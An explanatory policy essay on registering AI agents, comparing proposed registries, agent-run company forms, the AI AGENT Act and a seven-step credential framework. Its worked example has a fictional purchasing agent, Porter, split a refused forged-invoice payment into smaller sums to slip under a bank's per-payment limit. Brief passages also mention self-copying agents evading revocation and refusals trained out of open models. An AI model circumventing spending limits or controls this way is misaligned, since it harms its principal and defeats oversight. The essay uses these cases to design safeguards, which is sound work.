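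The registry could learn even more when shops check identifiers. If the furniture shop and the glove supplier both ask it about Porter, the registry gets a list of the shops Harbour Dental buys from. To avoid this, the registry could give the agent a signed certificate that shops can check without contacting anyone. A cancelled certificate might then keep working until it expired, so the registry would have to issue short-lived ones and renew them often.

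Leaks and government pressure are harder to prevent by design. An overreaching government could force the record holder to reveal who was behind an agent. In 2025 Chan and colleagues warned that losing anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, and concluded that binding agents to identities may not be appropriate everywhere. A nurse who uses an agent to send evidence of malpractice to a journalist has good reason not to register the agent. How well the workshop's escrow protected her would depend on the courts that control it.

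IDs can also point to the wrong person. If someone steals Porter's credentials and uses them to send spam, the ID points to Harbour Dental, which may not know how to prove its innocence. The 2024 paper therefore argues that an ID should probably never be the only evidence in an investigation.

Requiring IDs for agents would also affect people who don't use them. Hadfield and colleagues cite the internet company Cloudflare's finding that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. A website that demands IDs from agents has to work out which visitors are agents, and the obvious way is to make everyone prove that they are human. If a shop had a million human visitors a day and its test wrongly stopped 1% of them, it would turn away or delay 10,000 people every day. Blind people and others who struggle with visual puzzles would probably be stopped more often, while a capable agent might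 pass.

Websites could avoid some of this by rewarding agents that identify themselves. In 2025 Chan and colleagues proposed separate "agent channels", where agents could use a service faster or with fewer limits than on the pages meant for people. Most honest agents would then have a reason to use these channels, and the shop could avoid checking its human customers. An agent with something to hide would still pretend to be a person, but the shop could restrict the damage by limiting how quickly any visitor can place orders, without making anyone prove whether they are human.

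Requiring IDs from AI agents burdens people least where they already show identification. A person opening a bank account has to produce a passport or similar document, so asking an agent for its ID at the same point adds no burden for human customers. A news site that required IDs from agents would have to question readers who have never had to identify themselves to read an article.

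## How could registration be used to govern autonomous agents?

An agent ID can lead a court to the person behind an agent, but legislators still have to decide who must register, who must check and who pays for any damage. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it was unclear when an agent's actions would legally bind its user, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. Some banks have begun to block outside agents from customers' accounts, and a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley blamed the lack of an agreed way to verify them.

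Legal scholars have proposed several kinds of register for agents, and a few governments have proposed company forms for them. The proposals differ in how they would persuade people to register and in what a victim could do after an accident.

### Reasons to register

Hadfield would make registration compulsory and the register public. Each entry would link an agent to an accountable person or business with an address for legal papers. Anyone dealing with an agent would have to check its registration, as buyers would under her plan for frontier models. The registrar could revoke the registration of an agent that broke the law, and the agent would then lose its customers.

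The law would decide who is liable for an agent, and Hadfield's register would record that party's name. A legislature might choose the user who gave the instructions or the developer of the underlying model. Hadfield accepts that private registries could manage dealings between their own members, but argues that only a public one can help outsiders. For example, a cyclist knocked down by a delivery robot would not have joined a private registry.

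*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a registration scheme that relies more on rewards. The basic tier would give an agent a unique identifier. The standard tier would also record the agent's function, the deployer responsible for it, the data it may use and how autonomous it is. In return, the deployer would get legal protection modelled on limited liability, which courts could remove if the deployer abused it. For full registration, the deployer would also have to post a surety bond, which guarantees money for claims, and agree in advance how to resolve disputes.

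Werbach expects insurers to use registry records to price their policies, and the insurance to attract more registrants without a government mandate. That could work for companies that worry about lawsuits. But fraudsters would have no reason to register, and someone whose agent only makes low-risk purchases, such as printer paper, may not think the insurance is worth the effort of registering.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) also predicts some market demand for registration but gives four reasons why that demand would fall short. Accident victims don't choose whom they deal with. A deceptive agent can present false credentials. Some counterparties, such as money launderers, prefer anonymity. Others would rather not know an agent's identity, since checking costs money and ignorance gives them an excuse.

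They would therefore eventually require agents to register and businesses to verify them. A business that failed to check an agent's registration could share liability for harm the agent caused. Their argument fits older registries, where people registered most reliably when someone they needed would check that they had.

### Stopping an act or paying for it afterwards

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which is meant to stop harmful acts before they happen. A register that names the responsible person helps a victim only after the harm, and a bond helps only if it covers the loss. Under AULA, the responsible person writes the agent's limits into a legal document that software can also read, and links it to the agent's registry entry. Before each significant act, each party's software checks the act against those limits and allows it, blocks it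 or refers it to a person.

Software can reliably apply a £2,000 spending limit, but a ban on paying an "unreasonable" price would be much harder to apply because somebody has to interpret the word. The paper acknowledges that the benefit also depends on how many agents are registered, since both parties need compatible software. Simulations to measure how much harm the design would prevent were still under way in November 2026.

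The paper argues that AI companies should not run the registry, because they would be administering rules for their own products. A government could run it or accredit an independent body. Unlike Hadfield's register, the public record would not show the principal's name. Even an independent registrar would depend on Nooriam, the company that developed AULA's protocols, for technical specifications and certification, unless a standards body took them over.

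### Companies run by agents

Hadfield thinks agents may eventually need legal personhood, meaning the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. This status doesn't require feelings, and companies already have it. They gained it partly because tracing every deal back to individual shareholders was expensive.

Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. A public registry would list its owners and the public keys that others use to check its signatures. The managing agent would hold a private key and could issue tokens with narrower powers to other agents. For example, a token might allow purchases of up to $100. If an agent tried to spend more, the seller's check would fail and block the sale. The A-corp would be responsible for anything an agent did with its credentials, so it could not blame a sub-agent for exceeding its role.

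This would link each action to a human owner, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity. They also want "thick" identity, which would give the law a stable AI actor to punish and reward directly. They argue that agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so if the A-corp holds those resources, its managing agents have a reason to avoid fines and to share control only with agents that have the same goals. Badly organised A-corps would run out of money, and they expect those that survive to behave like a single actor.

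The argument for thick identity is less convincing than the one for thin identity. An agent that will finish its task in an hour has little reason to protect the company's savings, and the paper acknowledges that an owner could withdraw the assets. Competition also takes time to eliminate bad companies, and one of them might do serious damage first. But the register of owners would be useful even if agents ignored every fine.

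The historian Yuval Noah Harari has asked how anyone could hold an agent accountable when it has no money to lose and no body to imprison, according to Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026). Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, agrees that financial penalties cannot work on agents today, because agents cannot legally hold assets. An A-corp would have assets that a court could seize, so victims could recover money even if the penalty did not change the agent's behaviour.

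Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, is considering a trial of a similar form. Its Secretary of State and the founder of Norm Ai, the company leading the project, described it in July 2026 (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*). An agent would manage each "artificial intelligence company", which would have a single owner and keep a log of its activities. The owner would not be liable for the company's debts unless they gave it too little capital or used it to commit fraud or wilfully break the law.

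A committee would decide which companies could take part in Delaware's trial. Each company would have to tell its counterparties that it was a test entity and explain how to complain. Officials could suspend a company or ask a court to dissolve it. The trial would end after 30 months and exclude banking. These restrictions would limit any damage, but excluding banking means the trial would provide no evidence about agents that run banks.

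Argentina's government sent Congress a broader bill on May 29, 2026. It would require an "automated company" to declare its automation in its charter and include "Automatizada" in its name. The company would be liable with its assets for harm its agents caused. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog article by the three scholars behind the A-corp, describes the bill and criticizes it for having no registry of credentials and no duty to disclose the real owners. A victim might therefore be unable to work out which company's agent was responsible. The criticism is fair, although the scholars are promoting a rival design.

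Some American legislators want to rule out such companies. Marginal Revolution notes that several states have introduced bills to bar AI from legal personhood.

| Design | Why people would register | What a victim could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield's public register | The law requires it and counterparties must check | Sue the person in the entry |
| Werbach's three tiers | Legal protection and easier insurance | Sue the deployer; claim on the bond in the top tier |
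| AULA | Other parties' software can refuse unregistered agents | Use the record of the agent's authority in court |
| A-corp | Limited liability, and eventually a legal duty | Sue the company and, in some cases, its owners |
| Delaware's AI company | A liability shield during the trial | Sue the company or complain to the state |
| Argentina's automated company | Company status for a business that AI runs | Claim against the company's assets |

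### What governments ask for now

The closest thing to an agent registry in the United States is the AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced on July 21, 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would cover agents that consumers use for shopping and similar activities, and would require large platforms to admit authorised agents from other companies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The June draft applied to platforms with more than 50 million monthly users, according to CyberScoop.

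The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would keep a registry to track which agents users have chosen, evaluate the agents and list trusted providers, according to DLA Piper (2026). The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* explains that users' authorisation would have to be limited in scope and revocable, and that agents would have to keep records of their actions. Under the June draft, the FTC would certify independent bodies to vet the companies that supply agents.

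This gives providers a commercial reason to register, because an approved agent could use platforms that might otherwise block it. But the stated purpose of the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) is to promote competition and make it cheaper for consumers to switch services. An agent that one business uses to buy from another would probably fall outside the bill.

The standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. It has asked the public about threats to agents' security, and a concept paper examines whether existing login standards suit agents that work continuously across several systems, according to the National Law Review. One open question is whether an agent can inherit its user's permissions. None of this work requires anyone to register an agent.

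Some countries could instead extend the digital identities they already issue. Singapore's Corppass system covers companies and the employees who may act for them, and *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that the same idea extends naturally to an agent's authority. Vietnam's government went further in October 2026 and presented a draft law that would give software an electronic identity linked to its owner's. Estonia's bill for agent codes takes a similar approach. These schemes would help a business find the principal, but the business could not tell from a name alone whether the principal had authorised a particular payment.

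### A framework in seven steps

The framework below combines Hadfield's named principal and duty to check, the A-corp's limited credentials and AULA's check before each act. No government or scholar has proposed it in this form. It leaves out limited liability because none of its steps needs it.

1. Enter. Before an agent does anything on a statutory list of activities, its principal registers it. The entry names the principal, the product and the company operating it, and states what the agent may do.
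2. Issue a credential. The registrar gives the agent a signed credential that expires within a day. It states the limits on each payment and on total spending.
3. Check at the point of dealing. The bank or seller confirms that the credential is valid and covers the act. If it doesn't, the business refuses or asks the principal.
4. Log. Both parties record the credential, the request and the result. The operator also records which running copy acted and what information it used.
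5. Report. Anyone harmed can file a report with the agent's identifier, even if they don't know the principal's name. The registrar forwards it and looks for similar reports about the same product.
6. Suspend. The registrar can restrict or suspend one agent, or every agent that uses a faulty version. An emergency suspension lapses after a few days unless a tribunal extends it.
7. Appeal. The registrar gives written reasons, and the principal or the product's maker can challenge them before an independent tribunal.

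An agent's registry entry should name the operator because the principal, the person the agent acts for, may not be the only one influencing it. The Regulatory Review describes how a developer could set up a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue with the developer, without the user seeing the instruction. The legal scholar Christina Lee calls such developers "shadow principals" and argues that agency law does not clearly account for them.

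#### An agent that exceeds its authority

Suppose Harbour Dental, the fictional practice, registers its purchasing agent, Porter. The practice manager limits Porter to £2,000 per payment and £5,000 a month. A criminal then emails a forged invoice for an £18,000 dental chair, and Porter tries to pay it.

The bank checks Porter's credential and refuses to pay the £18,000 because it is over the limit for a single payment. If the bank had checked only Porter's identity, it would have known whose agent Porter was but would still have paid the criminal.

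Porter still has to pay the invoice, so it divides the sum into ten payments of £1,800, each below the £2,000 limit. The bank allows the first two, which come to £3,600, and refuses the third because it would bring the month's total to £5,400, above the monthly limit. Without that monthly limit, the bank would have allowed all ten.

If Porter could use accounts at two banks, each might allow £3,600 without knowing about the other. The registrar could keep a running total, but it would see much more of the practice's spending. A simpler solution is to give each bank a limit of £2,500. Each would allow only one payment of £1,800, and the total loss would still be £3,600.

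The manager notices the payments the next morning and reports them. Porter's logs contain the forged invoice and show that the agent split the payment after the bank refused it. The registrar finds 40 similar reports about the same version of Porter. Suspending only Harbour Dental's agent would leave other customers exposed, but suspending the whole version would stop a million people's shopping. The registrar therefore bars that version from paying new recipients for three days. Harbour Dental can still pay its bills by hand.

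Porter's maker appeals, arguing that the real fault was the practice's poor email filter. The tribunal can compare the logs from all 40 cases. If Porter also split payments at practices with good filters, the maker's argument is weak.

Someone still has to bear the £3,600 loss. One possible rule would make the principal responsible for payments within the agent's limits and the bank responsible for any payments it allowed beyond them. If the bank had ignored the monthly limit and paid all ten instalments, it would owe Harbour Dental £14,400. The practice could also sue Porter's maker for the remaining £3,600 if the product was defective.

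### Raising requirements with the stakes

A check is worth making when it prevents more harm than it costs. Suppose it costs 1p and prevents one fraud in every 100,000 payments. It would save an average of 10p on each £10,000 transfer but only 0.005p on each £5 purchase, so checking every small purchase would waste money.

The amount of money involved is a poor guide to some dangers, though. A £200 order for biological materials might do far more harm than the theft of £10,000. The requirements should therefore depend on the type of act and whether it can be reversed, as well as on the amount. Hadfield and colleagues compare this with the rules for people, who need identification to open a bank account but not to pay cash in a shop.

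| What the agent wants to do | What it might have to show |
|---|---|
| Read a public web page | Nothing |
| Buy something cheap and pay in advance | Nothing, or a valid identifier |
| Order goods on credit | A valid identifier and a spending limit |
| Transfer a large sum | Its principal, its authority for the payment and its current status |
| Rent many AI chips or order biological materials | All of these, test results for the product and a named person's approval |

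Arbel and colleagues suggest a lighter version of their registration mandate that would begin with finance, healthcare, critical infrastructure and activities such as driving, where an accident can injure strangers. Starting there would also give a new registrar time to find mistakes before millions of small businesses had to register.

### Where to check

A registrar cannot watch every agent, but many agents depend on a few kinds of company. Of these, banks are the most promising checkpoint because they already have to identify their customers and can refuse payments. Hadfield and colleagues also suggest procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents. Warner has urged the Treasury to write rules for agents in financial services, according to Biometric Update.

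Banks could also benefit from registration. A bank that blocks all outside agents loses business from customers who want to use one, and a reliable credential would let it admit some of them. Harbour Dental would then have a reason to register Porter even without the threat of a fine.

Cloud providers rent out the computers on which many agents run, and could ask customers who operate large numbers of agents for proof of registration. They would probably need a legal duty to check. Arbel and colleagues expect sellers of computing power to prefer registered A-corps, because a seller could enforce contracts against them, but a seller that takes payment in advance has little need to sue.

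Operators of power grids and other infrastructure could refuse instructions from outside agents that lack a valid registration. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that several such companies are working with Nvidia's safety software for agents, which could apply the rule automatically. Large shopping and social media platforms could also refuse unregistered consumer agents, though the AI AGENT Act would have to prevent them from using the checks to exclude competitors.

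Hadfield and colleagues warn that an agent shut out of banks could use cryptocurrency instead, since it generally requires no proof of identity and payments are hard to reverse. Strict banking rules could push agents towards it. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly tells them to use it. This would help with ordinary products from cooperative companies, but a criminal could train the refusal out of an open model.

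### Objections and replies

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) argues that agents don't need a new legal regime. Agents usually act through interfaces that other companies control, so a restaurant's system could reject an agent's order for a thousand pizzas. Developers can also train agents to be loyal to their users and to explain a plan before carrying it out, so the user can correct it. The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch likewise argues that tort law needs only targeted changes, according to The Regulatory Review.

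Their argument works well for a pizza order, where the restaurant can see that something is wrong, but less well for Porter's £1,800 payments, each of which looks normal to a bank that doesn't know the practice's limits. Kolt (2026) is also more doubtful about conventional controls, because agents can make decisions that nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale that make monitoring difficult. He argues for new technical and legal infrastructure.

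Existing liability law also has a gap. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is liable for an employee's wrongdoing only if the employee has committed a legal wrong. If an agent has no legal duties, a court may struggle to find a wrong for which to hold its user liable. A legislature could fix this by making users directly liable, without making the agent a legal person. Desai and Riedl's controls would still be useful under that rule, and registration would add a way to find the user and check the agent's limits.

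Many dangerous agents will never register. A thief can run an agent at home, and a foreign company may ignore the registrar. But both may need a bank, cloud provider or seller that checks registration. Foreign agents could use credentials from countries with similar standards, as foreign companies already rely on registration in their own countries. An agent that could copy itself to other computers would be harder to control, because revoking its credential would block it from some services but wouldn't stop the copies.

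Criminals would also steal credentials from registered agents. Short expiry times and narrow limits reduce what a thief can take. If someone stole Porter's credential at the start of the month, the bank would allow at most the monthly limit of £5,000 in payments. However, a thief who controlled the practice manager's account could raise the limits, so any increase should need confirmation through a separate device. Under AULA, cancelling a credential would also cancel any the agent had passed to its sub-agents.

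A registrar with the power to suspend agents could use it against lawful users. A government might cut off an opposition party's fundraising agent before an election. As with a model registry, the statute should set the grounds on which the registrar can act and the deadlines it must meet. Suspending an agent should also never prevent its principal from acting in person. These protections depend on independent courts, and in a country without such courts, registration would give the government another means of control.

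Company forms for agents could shield owners from liability. Suppose an owner puts £10,000 into an A-corp and its agent causes £1 million of damage. With ordinary limited liability, the victims could recover at most 1% of their losses from the company. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already hold owners directly liable in many cases where the owners could have prevented the harm, and that legislators could extend this liability if experience showed the need. They also argue that punishing an owner who could not have prevented the harm would have no deterrent effect.

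Rewarding registration with limited liability could leave accident victims to bear the cost. Hadfield and colleagues warn that legal personhood for agents could let people avoid liability by passing it to an agent, and they note that existing law may be able to hold people accountable without personhood. Compulsory insurance or a bond, based on the damage the agent could do, would be a better way to compensate victims. If legislators want to encourage registration, access to banks and platforms is a safer reward than limited liability.

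Registration could also burden people who give their software away. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read email and run commands on a user's own machine, became popular within a few days in late January 2026. By March, more than 260,000 people had bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*. Its creator could not name every user, and having to post a bond for each copy would have ended the project.

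Whoever uses an agent for an activity that requires registration should register it, rather than whoever publishes the code. A student who uses OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort her own email would register nothing. If she wanted it to move money from her bank account, she would register it herself, ideally through a free form that her bank had already partly filled in. Vetting is harder to make cheap than registration. If banks accepted only agents tested by an approved body, a volunteer project might be unable to pay for the tests, and its users would have to switch to a large company's agent. A government could pay to test widely used open-source agents, or let banks accept untested ones with low spending limits.
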